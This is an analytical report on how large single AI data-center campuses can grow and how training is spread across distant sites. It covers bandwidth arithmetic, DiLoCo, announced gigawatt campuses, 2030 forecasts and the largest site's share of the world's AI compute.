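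Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips use about as much power as Huawei's, the cluster would need 70–90 MW. Even a successful run at that size would be weak evidence that the software can run a gigawatt-scale cluster.

**Demand and money**

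According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they have less revenue to pay for a campus costing tens of billions of dollars. But Chinese customers also want more chips than they can get. Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If chips were plentiful, money could become the main limit, unless the state paid for part of the campus.

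**A preference for many smaller sites**

China might also spread new chips across many sites. Its AI industry has dozens of developers, local governments compete for projects, and the state is building networks to link distant data centers. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud expects training to keep moving west for cheap power, while the computing that serves users moves east to be near them.

Yet China's compute is not unusually scattered today, since the gap between the two countries' largest sites is about as large as the gap in their chip supply. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The largest American site had almost six times as much compute as VNET's site in March 2026 and 12 times as much in November.

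Importing three million H200s wouldn't automatically produce a record site. VNET's campus holds about 7% of the compute in China, and the same share of the new chips would be only about 200,000 H100-equivalents. To match Colossus 2, one company would have to obtain half the imports and install them all on one campus.

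## Can several sites act as one when a single site runs out of power?

Several sites can train one AI model together, and companies already do this between nearby buildings. Over dedicated optical fiber, sites 1,000 km apart can be almost as efficient as one. In a test at that distance, training was about 4% slower, though the test used only about 3,000 chips. A local power shortage therefore limits the size of a campus much more than the size of a training run. Companies still prefer large campuses where they can get the power, mainly because one site is simpler to run.

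### What the chips have to exchange

A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, its parameters. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change every parameter so that the model predicts the text slightly better. The list of proposed changes is the gradient. Engineers divide this work among chips in several ways:

- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer of the model, so the chips must exchange results several times per layer.
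- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers, and each group passes its results to the next.
- Data parallelism gives each group a complete copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups need to combine their gradients only once per step.

Of the ways to split training across GPUs, data parallelism works best over long distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has trained models on about 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since Llama 4. Meta kept tensor parallelism inside small zones of each building and used data parallelism between buildings, so only 11.3% of the traffic left a building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), also from Meta, describes a design that keeps each copy of the model within one building.

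A site therefore needs enough capacity for at least one copy of the model, which is a small share of a gigawatt campus. Even a copy spread over 10,000 GPUs would need only 19 megawatts, at the 1.9 kilowatts per GPU estimated for Colossus 2.

### Two sites 1,000 km apart

Suppose two sites train a model with 1 trillion parameters, using 16 bits for each number in the gradient and taking 5 seconds per step. Each site first adds up the gradients from its own chips, then sends the total to the other:

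1 trillion × 16 bits = 16 terabits per step, in each direction

This amount depends on the size of the model and stays the same however many chips each site has. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel 1 km through fiber, so the minimum delay is:

1,000 km × 5 microseconds = 5 milliseconds one way

That is 0.1% of the step. The bandwidth needed depends on how much of the exchange can happen while the chips are still calculating. If none of it can, and the owner accepts a 5% slowdown, the exchange has to finish in 250 milliseconds, including the delay:

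16 terabits ÷ 0.245 seconds = 65 terabits per second (Tbps)

A pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or about 51 terabits per second (Tbps), so two pairs would be enough. If the exchange could overlap with the whole step, 3.2 Tbps would be enough. Real systems need a rate in between, because the gradients become available only in the later part of each step.

| What the two sites do | Data crossing the link | Bandwidth needed | Does it tolerate the distance? |
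|---|---|---|---|
| Split each layer (tensor parallelism) | Results from every layer | Delay is the limit | No |
| Synchronize at every step | 16 terabits each way per 5-second step | 3.2–65 Tbps | Yes, with dedicated fiber |
| Synchronize every 24 steps | 16 terabits each way per 2 minutes | 0.13 Tbps | Yes, easily |
| Reinforcement learning, with attempts generated at one site | 16 terabits one way per minute, plus a little text | 0.27 Tbps | Yes, easily |

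Tensor parallelism between sites fails however much fiber the owner installs, because each exchange is delayed by at least 5 milliseconds. With 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, the chips would wait at least 2 seconds (400 × 5 milliseconds) every time a small part of the batch passed through the model, and each training step includes many such passes.

Real links are slower than the theoretical minimum. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers about 1,000 km apart, where the minimum is 10. Long links also lose more data. Li and colleagues report that Meta's network loses packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building. Under the usual protocol for these networks, the sender must resend the lost packet and everything sent after it. On a 400 Gbps connection with a 10-millisecond round trip, one lost packet means resending about 500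 megabytes.

Software can also waste available bandwidth. Li and colleagues simulated 1,024 groups of GPUs passing small pieces of the gradient around a ring. A delay of 1 millisecond slowed this design badly because each piece was so small that the chips spent most of their time waiting. Adding up the gradients within each building first avoids most of these transfers.

### How much speed does a real run lose?

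NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data center and then with the GPUs split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The split run ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. The share of the chips' peak performance that went into useful calculation fell from 51% to 49%.

If a gigawatt of computers lost the same 4%, the loss would waste about $210 million a year at Epoch AI's prices for servers and network equipment. Waiting a year for power would cost far more. But NVIDIA tested a small cluster, whose GPUs would need only about 4 MW if they were H100s. The small size makes the test easier, because a gigawatt cluster would finish each step sooner and have less time to exchange gradients, unless it also processed more text per step.

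The best way to divide a job between sites can also depend on the type of model, so an owner may need to change the division when the model changes. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many specialized parts but use only a few for each word. Extra experts make the gradient larger without adding much calculation. On a small test cluster where the link between groups had a sixteenth of the bandwidth within each group, Li and colleagues found that a 128-expert model trained 49% faster when pipeline parallelism crossed the link instead of data parallelism. For a model without experts, data parallelism was 28% faster.

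### Ten gigawatts spread over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* applied this arithmetic in 2025 to a hypothetical training run using 10 GW of facility power. Its plan places data centers beside 23 gas power plants between Illinois, New Jersey and Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km fiber ring.

The sites would hold 3.7 million GPUs and train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days. Larger batches would allow more time between exchanges, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI extrapolated that limit to 1.1 billion tokens (word fragments), which gives just under 5 seconds per step. It allowed 250 milliseconds for synchronization:

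- The signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.
- The gradient is 72 trillion × 16 bits, or about 1,150 terabits. Links of 6,000 Tbps would carry it in about 190 milliseconds.
- The total is about 220 milliseconds, so the run would take at most five extra days.

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated the cost at $410 million, made up of $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. By comparison, the buildings would cost $90 billion and the racks $150 billion.

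That network estimate is probably too low, because it doesn't list the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. At 800 Gbps per channel, each link needs 7,500 transceivers at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion. Even with them included, the network would be less than 2% of the total cost.

The power supply is a weaker part of the plan. The largest plant on the list, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of its maximum output over a year because it runs mainly when demand peaks, and the grid can't spare its power then. Most of the 23 plants are in PJM's territory, which is already short of capacity for peak hours. The data centers would have to reduce their demand at those times, and a heat wave could affect many of them at once. Epoch AI itself thinks these particular plants are unlikely to be able to provide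 so much power, and uses them to show roughly what the region could supply.

Reliability is another difficulty. Suppose each site is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and any outage stops the whole run. With 23 sites, the run would be down 2.3% of the time. Engineers can program the remaining sites to continue without the failed one, but that makes the software more complex.

### Synchronizing rarely

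DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies synchronize. The sites then calculate:

combined change = average over all sites of (parameters at the last synchronization − parameters now)

An optimizer treats this as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, which every site then adopts. Sites that synchronize every 100 steps send about a hundredth as much data as they would if they synchronized after every step. But the copies drift apart between synchronizations, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

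*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which sites do not need to wait for each other. The system divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step while the chips keep calculating. If a site fails, the others continue without it.

The next table compares their results with other low-communication runs. The INTELLECT-1 figures come from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and the last two rows come from 0G, a company that promotes decentralized AI.

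| Run | Parameters | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 groups of chips | Text score 69.8, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 8 groups of chips | Text score 68.0, compared with 67.8; image score 55.3, compared with 56.2 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 8 groups across the United States | About as fast as in one data center |
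| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Contributors on the internet | 7 minutes of synchronizing after every 38 of training |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | More than 70 contributors | 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | Simulated 1 Gbps links | Short proof of concept (4,000 steps) |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's summary of the work, reports that the 12-billion-parameter run used links of 2–5 Gbps and finished more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same network. The full paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large conventional run would install more bandwidth first.

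The near-equal scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a method could waste a third of its computing without much effect on them. In a separate experiment, the same team gave a 2-billion-parameter model 50% more computing, and its average text score rose by less than one point. Epoch AI, citing earlier research on DiLoCo, estimates that going from one group to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. By that estimate, a gigawatt split across eight sites would train a model about as well as 670 MW at one site.

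An owner who can install fiber will probably lose less by synchronizing at every step than by using DiLoCo. DiLoCo is more useful where bandwidth is scarce or failures are frequent. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a chip failed about every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo still spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips. The 27% that Google's summary gives for ordinary training is for a system that has to stop after every failure.

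All these models are small by current standards. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the public internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional runs, according to Epoch AI. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which tested models of up to a billion parameters, notes that DiLoCo's synchronization still needs a lot of bandwidth and works poorly when machines are slow or fail.

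### Reinforcement learning needs less contact

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as math or programming problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the machines generate attempts, which they can do without contacting each other. They occasionally need the latest parameters, and they send back text, which is far smaller than the parameters. Even 100 million tokens at 32 bits each are only 3.2 gigabits.

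The machines generating attempts can also work from slightly old parameters, often 2 to 5 steps behind, so they can keep running while a new version is being sent to them. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in a run called INTELLECT-2. Clark (2025) counted 18 contributors across America, Australia and northern Europe early in the run. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

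Distance can still leave GPUs waiting if the software sends the same parameters between sites more than once. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which 16 GPUs in one data center updated a 9-billion-parameter model and 8 in another generated attempts. When all 8 fetched the parameters over the long link, each waited 7.8 seconds out of a 68-second step, or 11%. When one pair fetched them and passed them on locally, that pair waited 2.5 seconds and the others 0.45, an average of 1.4% of the step. Loading the parameters into spare memory in advance hid the remaining delay.

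Prime Intellect nevertheless trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralized cluster, though training over long distances can still be useful when it isn't a company's first choice.

### Networks that companies have built

Microsoft connects its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia with a dedicated fiber network. A signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel the 700 miles (1,130 km) between them in each direction. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, chief technology officer Mark Russinovich says training now needs several data centers.

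Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added more than 120,000 fiber miles in a year. Fiber miles usually count each strand in a cable separately, so the cables are much shorter. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. That is over 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for the 10 GW ring, although Microsoft's network also serves many other sites and purposes.

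Neither Microsoft announcement gives a speed for one job running across both campuses. The Wisconsin campus had not yet opened when Microsoft presented the network in November 2025. A year later, the two sites together had about 1 GW of IT power and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 had alone. Microsoft can also use the network to give each campus separate work, so a shared network doesn't prove that the sites train one model synchronously.

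Google has done this for longer. SemiAnalysis reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers, but Transformer notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unknown. Epoch AI suspects that the later Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four neighboring buildings drawing 20–200 MW in total. A single campus could now easily supply that much power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained across many sites and xAI's Grok 3 as trained at a single site.

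### China's reported 98%

In December 2025, China opened an experimental network that joins computing centers in about 40 cities. News reports said it made distant centers 98% as efficient as a single center. Gizmodo (2025) traces the figure to the project's director, Liu Yunjie, who gave it to the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

The 98% compares the efficiency of linked centers with that of a single center. Particle.news' *China Activates Nationwide AI Network Linking 40 Cities at Near Single-Center Efficiency* adds that each training iteration took about 16 seconds, but doesn't give the number of chips used in the test or the distance between the centers. The network spans about 2,000 km, though the centers in the test may have been closer together.

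A separate transfer test gives a better idea of the network's capacity. Tom's Hardware describes sending 72 terabytes of telescope data over about 1,000 km, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the time as 1.6 hours. The speed was therefore:

72 terabytes × 8 bits ÷ 5,760 seconds = 100 Gbps

That matches the capacity of one of the network's channels. *China unveils largest AI supercomputer* (Aliyeva, 2025) quotes a remark about models with hundreds of billions of parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of a 300-billion-parameter model would be 4.8 terabits, so sending it within 16 seconds would take 300 Gbps, or three channels. The 98% figure is therefore plausible for a modest cluster with long steps, but it is weak evidence about a gigawatt campus, which would need far more bandwidth if it trained larger models with shorter steps.

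### Does the limit on one site still matter?

Those who think the power limit at a single site matters little point out that smaller sites are easier to power. According to Epoch AI, requests for more than 200 MW took over 55 months to process, and utilities prefer smaller loads because a small customer that fails is easier to replace. An owner can also keep adding sites after the first one is full.

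Splitting the work across sites can also save construction time. At Stargate Abilene's pace, building two seven-building campuses at the same time would take about 27 months, compared with 40 months for a single 2 GW campus, if both sites had enough workers and power.

Some of the claims behind this position are out of date. Li and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that power constraints prevent a single location from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs working in step, but Colossus 2 had 440,000 GPUs that summer. Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation, but the turbines in Southaven have since exceeded a gigawatt.

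The case for large campuses is mostly practical. Long links can fail, cables between states need permits, and each extra site needs its own permits, staff and spare parts. A single campus can also run any training method that works across several sites. But if researchers found a better method that needed constant communication, the owner of 23 scattered sites couldn't use it across all of them. Distance matters even within a building, and Microsoft builds its Fairwater data centers with two stories to shorten the cables between chips.

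Epoch AI expects companies to seek as much power as possible at each site and to spread a training run across several sites only when they have to. Above 10 GW, it expects them to prefer a network of sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

| Workload | How much does the single-site limit matter? |
|---|---|
| Answering users | Hardly at all, since each answer needs only a small group of chips |
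| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Little, even with ordinary long-distance links |
| Training synchronized at every step, with dedicated fiber | A few percent of speed in small tests, plus more complex software |
| Training over ordinary internet links | A lot, since low-communication methods can waste computing |
| Experiments with methods that need constant communication | A lot, if they need more chips than one site can power |

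Spreading a training run over several sites gets around a weak local grid, but it doesn't reduce the total electricity needed. Ten 1 GW sites in a region that is short of power plants would add as much to the shortage as one 10 GW campus. To avoid that, the owner has to choose regions with spare generating capacity or build new plants.

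## How large could one site become by 2030, and what share of all compute would it hold?

The largest AI campus will probably have 4 to 5 GW of IT power at the end of 2030, three to four times as much as Colossus 2 has now. This estimate is rough because visible construction extends only to 2028, and most of the bigger announced campuses are still plans. Colossus 2 holds about 4% of the world's AI compute, and the largest site in 2028 may hold a smaller share even though it will be much bigger.

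### What forecasters expected

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that campuses of 1 to 5 GW would likely be possible by 2030. At the time, Meta had just trained one of its largest models on a cluster that needed 27 MW. The low end of the range came from Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end from reports that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a 5 GW campus. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, had said that the country had sites for 1 GW but that one for 5 GW would be hard to find.

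Northern Virginia's nearly 300 data centers had 5 GW of connections, which Epoch AI expected to grow to about 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI thought a single campus above 10 GW was unlikely because it would need more power than that whole region. A campus built beside an existing power plant would have less power available. At least 27 American plants were larger than 2.5 GW, but their owners had probably already sold much of the output, and the newest plants above 3 GW had taken about five years to build.

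Three campuses reached the low end of the range in 2026, four years early. None is near the top. Colossus 2, for example, needs about 1.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

The study's forecast of about 30 GW for American AI data centers by 2030 now looks much too low. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 46% of the world's AI compute. If the other sites get the same compute per megawatt, the world total is 15.7 ÷ 0.46, or about 34 GW of IT power. The American share would be about 25 GW, or at least 30 GW with cooling and losses.

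Later forecasts extended past trends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system in 2030 would need 9 GW, two million chips and $200 billion of hardware. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projected 4 to 16 GW for the largest training runs. But a run can use several sites, and the analysis did not model whether anyone could supply that much power.

The 9 GW projection is based on power roughly doubling every year, which implies 2.25 GW in 2028. That is almost exactly the IT power expected at Fairwater Wisconsin that year, so current construction fits a yearly doubling better than the faster trend of the past two years.

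### The trend runs ahead of construction

If the record for IT power at one site kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in October 2026, the record 19 months later, in May 2028, would be:

1,037 MW × 2^(19 ÷ 10) = 3,870 MW, or about 3.9 GW

Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest campus that Epoch AI projects for that month, would have 2,263 MW, or 58% of this. Even at 1.4 times Epoch AI's estimate, the site would have 3.2 GW, which is still too little. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to all the records, gives a 90% prediction interval of about 2.7 to 8.1 GW for May 2028, so the site's projected capacity is below the interval.

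A new campus is unlikely to close the gap in time. Even if it broke ground in January 2027 and matched Colossus 2's record of 16 months, it would have only 1 GW of facility power by May 2028.

Expanding an existing campus is more promising but would still require record speed. Colossus 2 added about 1,000 MW in the 13 months to November 2026, or 77 MW a month. To reach 3.9 GW by May 2028, it would have to add 150 MW a month. Its owner would need to work on about twice as many buildings at once, with twice the turbines, chips and electricians.

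AI compute could keep growing as quickly despite the gap, because owners may build more campuses instead of larger ones, and better chips make up for some of the missing power. In January 2028, Hyperion should have 47% of the power that the trend predicts for the largest site but about 77% of the compute (4.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with 5.3 million).

### Announced campuses of 5 GW or more

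Developers have announced campuses far larger than any under construction. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), companies proposed 181 GW of large data centers in 2025, twice the 2024 total. The seven largest campuses on its list total 45 GW.

Land is weak evidence that a planned campus will be built, because a developer can reserve it cheaply. An air permit shows that regulators would allow a power plant, but not that anyone will pay for it. Orders for turbines and transformers are better evidence, since manufacturers usually want a deposit. A contract with an AI company can help pay for the rest of the campus, and construction shows that someone is already spending heavily.

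| Campus | Announced size | AI customer | Power supply | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 5 GW | Meta | Approval for three gas plants, seven more awaiting a vote | About 2 GW under way |
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | OpenAI, for the first 1 GW | Gas, solar and nuclear (planned) | 1 GW under way |
| SB Energy, southern Ohio | 10 GW | OpenAI (unconfirmed) | Part of a plan announced in March 2026 | Unconfirmed |
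| Fermi America, Amarillo, Texas | 11 GW | None listed | Nuclear, gas, solar and wind (proposed) | None listed |
| Wonder Valley, Alberta | 7.5 GW | None listed | Gas (proposed) | None listed |
| Data City, Laredo, Texas | 5 GW | None listed | Hydrogen, wind, solar and gas (proposed) | None listed |
| GW Ranch, Pecos County, Texas | 5 GW | None listed | Gas and batteries (proposed) | None listed |

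For the last four, Uptime Institute lists a developer, a location and a proposed source of energy. Some of these developers may also have obtained permits or ordered equipment, but the list doesn't include that information. The list gives Hyperion's size as 7 GW, but Entergy's proposed plants and power lines would support a campus of about 5 GW.

Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026) is the source for OpenAI's role in Ohio. It also links Microsoft to a 9 GW campus in Utah and an 8 GW campus in West Virginia. An automated search tool compiled this census in about 15 minutes, so its entries need checking. The census lists 55 American campuses with announced sizes of at least 1 GW, only eight of which were operating or expanding.

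Even the two best-documented campuses have only 1 to 2 GW under construction. A 5 GW campus made up of buildings like those at Stargate Abilene would need 34 of them. At Abilene's pace, that would take:

16 months + 33 × 1.9 months = 79 months

A campus that broke ground in January 2027 would therefore be complete in the summer of 2033. To finish by the end of 2030, its builders would have to open a building every month, twice the rate at Abilene. At Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the campus would cost $150 billion.

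**How much to discount the announcements**

Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the large projects they propose and half of those to reach their planned capacity, so it concludes that data centers will use 25% of the proposed power. Proposals since 2021 total 306 GW, so about 77 GW would come into use. That estimate may be too low, because projects that fall short of their planned size would still use some power. But only 12% of the projects from 2021 to 2024 had a first phase running, and 51% were uncertain, delayed, stalled or canceled.

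An average discount can't predict the size of the largest site. If each of the six campuses of 5 GW or more on Uptime Institute's list had a 25% chance of reaching full size, there would be an 82% chance (1 − 0.75⁶) that at least one would. But Uptime Institute sets no deadline, and the largest projects probably have worse odds than the average one. The projects also compete for the same turbines and investors, so their chances aren't independent. A 5 GW campus therefore looks likely eventually, but much less likely by 2030.

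### A range for 2030

The next table compares five assumptions about the largest site at the end of 2030. The costs use Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

| Assumption | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No site grows beyond current projections | 2.3 GW | $86 billion |
| Hyperion reaches 5 GW of facility power | 4.2 GW | $160 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin keeps growing after May 2028, at Colossus 2's recent pace | 4.7 GW | $180 billion |
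| The record doubles every 20 months after May 2028 | 6.7 GW | $250 billion |
| The record keeps doubling every ten months | 37 GW | $1.4 trillion |

The last row is not realistic, because one site would need more power than all the world's AI data centers have today. The 6.7 GW site is possible, but with cooling and losses it would need about 8 GW, more than the 6.8 GW capacity of the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest American power plant.

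The estimate of 4 to 5 GW is based on the two middle rows. Reaching that size would still require things to go well, because Entergy doesn't expect to finish Hyperion's extra plants until the early 2030s and nobody has kept up Colossus 2's pace for four years. The wider range of 2.5 to 7 GW allows for long delays or a much faster builder.

### Will power, chips or money run out first?

The world's AI compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, the power they need grows by a factor of 2.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.9. Another year at that rate would add about 29 GW of IT power worldwide, including 21 GW in the United States, and would cost about $1.1 trillion. Each of the three possible limits makes that hard to achieve.

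Including cooling and losses, 21 GW of IT power requires 25 to 30 GW of electricity. That is about half the generating capacity the United States added in 2025, most of which was solar and batteries. Uptime Institute found that two thirds of the projects proposed in 2025 would rely on the grid alone. Delays in getting power have already changed some plans, including OpenAI's expansion at Abilene, which it gave up.

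The main counterargument is that a power shortage would delay growth but not stop it, because AI companies can afford to build their own supply. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power equipment to cost about 40% as much as the GPUs it served by 2030, and thought developers could greatly expand gas or solar power within three to five years.

**Chips.** Only a few companies make high-bandwidth memory or assemble it with processors into finished chips. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* argues that the cost of new factories and a shortage of skilled workers make it hard to expand quickly. Epoch AI finds that demand for chips still exceeds supply, and that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect the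 wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Chip supply has also grown faster than expected. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. In 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training by 2030. At recent growth rates, the world's total stock, which is used both for training and for serving users, would pass that number in late 2027.

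Spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Research firm IDC expects global investment in AI infrastructure to pass $1 trillion only by 2029, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. IDC may count fewer kinds of spending, but its forecast suggests that $1.1 trillion within a year would be very difficult.

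However, Epoch AI concluded in its August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading AI companies. Demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than supply, which gives investors a reason to keep paying.

Idle equipment would help settle whether power or chips are the tighter limit, since a power shortage should leave chips in storage and a chip shortage should leave halls with power standing empty. Oracle's deliveries to Abilene roughly kept pace with the buildings, so neither chips nor halls sat idle for long there. For the industry as a whole, Epoch AI assumes a three-month delay between a chip's sale and its first use, so its totals can't show whether the delay is getting longer.

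Power is likely to limit the largest American site first, because all its electricity has to reach one place. Chip supply may limit the national total for another year or so, because a company that can't get 3 GW in one place can still put its chips in ten smaller sites. If growth continues at the present rate, costs will nearly double each year, and money could become the tightest limit before 2030.

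### Could data centers in orbit avoid the limit?

SpaceX and Google are among the companies that have proposed putting AI chips on satellites, where they would need no grid connection, land or gas. In a suitable orbit, panels with 25% efficiency would produce about 340 watts per square meter almost all the time, so 1 GW would take about 3 square kilometers of panels. Satellites have no air or water around them to carry heat away, so they would have to radiate it into space. Radiating 1 GW at 60°C would take at least 0.8 square kilometers of two-sided radiators.

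Weight is a bigger problem for orbital computing. If the satellites weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt of them would weigh 10,000 metric tons and take 100 launches of 100 tons each. Technicians also couldn't easily replace failed chips, and the satellites would be more like thousands of small linked sites than one campus. Orbital computing might eventually add to the world's total compute, but it is unlikely to produce the largest site by 2030.

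### The largest site's share of compute

To calculate a site's share, one needs an estimate of all the chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing three months for installation, the chips running at the end of November 2026 are those sold by the end of August. If the total grew at 2.6 times a year, it had reached:

20.2 million × 2.6^(8 ÷ 12) = 38 million H100-equivalents

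Colossus 2, with 1.475 million, therefore has 3.9% of the world's AI compute. About 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, so Colossus 2 has about 5.4% of American AI compute.

The same method gives the shares for other dates. The March 2025 figure relies on the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world's stock tripled during 2025.

| Date | Largest site by compute | H100-equivalents | World total | Share of world | Share of US |
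|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 6.7 million | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 | 20.2 million | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 38 million | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| May 2028 (projected) | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4,500,000 | 154 million | 2.9% | 4.1% |

The 2028 share depends mostly on how fast total compute grows. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the total would be 105 million H100-equivalents and Fairwater Wisconsin would have 4.3% of it. If the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year and the largest site kept to its past rate of 3.3-fold a year, that site would have 8.4 million H100-equivalents, or 5.5% of the total.

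Today's share is uncertain too. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Power figures offer a partial check. Colossus 2 has 7.9% of the IT power in Epoch AI's database, which covers an estimated 46% of the world's compute, so this method gives the site a 3.7% share of the world total. The database's coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, so the share could be between 2.4% and 6.3%.

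One site's share of the world's AI power in 2030 can only be estimated as a range. Epoch AI has called a world total of 100 GW plausible for that year, and a 4.5 GW site would have about 4.5% of it. If the world's AI power kept growing by a factor of 1.9 each year, the total would exceed 400 GW and the same site would have about 1%.

**China**

VNET's campus in Ulanqab, the largest known Chinese site, has 123,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about 3% of China's total if the country still had 10% of the world's compute, or 3.8 million H100-equivalents. But China's supply has probably grown more slowly than the world's this year, so the campus's share is probably higher. It is 7% using ChinaTalk's lower estimate of China's compute, and would be 11% using Chip Briefing's even lower count of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

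By late 2027, VNET's campus should have between 260,000 and 388,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which chips it uses. If China adds about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly what Huawei can make, the country would have around 3.8 million in the spring of 2028, and VNET's share would be 7–10%. Large imports of Nvidia chips would reduce that share unless many of them went to the same campus.

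### Why bigger sites need not concentrate compute

Fairwater Wisconsin should have three times as much compute in May 2028 as Colossus 2 has now, but the world's total would be four times as large, so the largest site's share would fall. Several other campuses should also have millions of H100-equivalents by then.

Compute is much more concentrated by owner than by site. The five largest sites hold about 13% of the world's compute. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Each company spreads its chips over many locations.

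A company that uses AI chips could also come to control a large part of the world's compute by renting from several owners, even if no single campus held more than a few percent. OpenAI rents capacity this way, and its compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, growing faster than the world's total in 2025.
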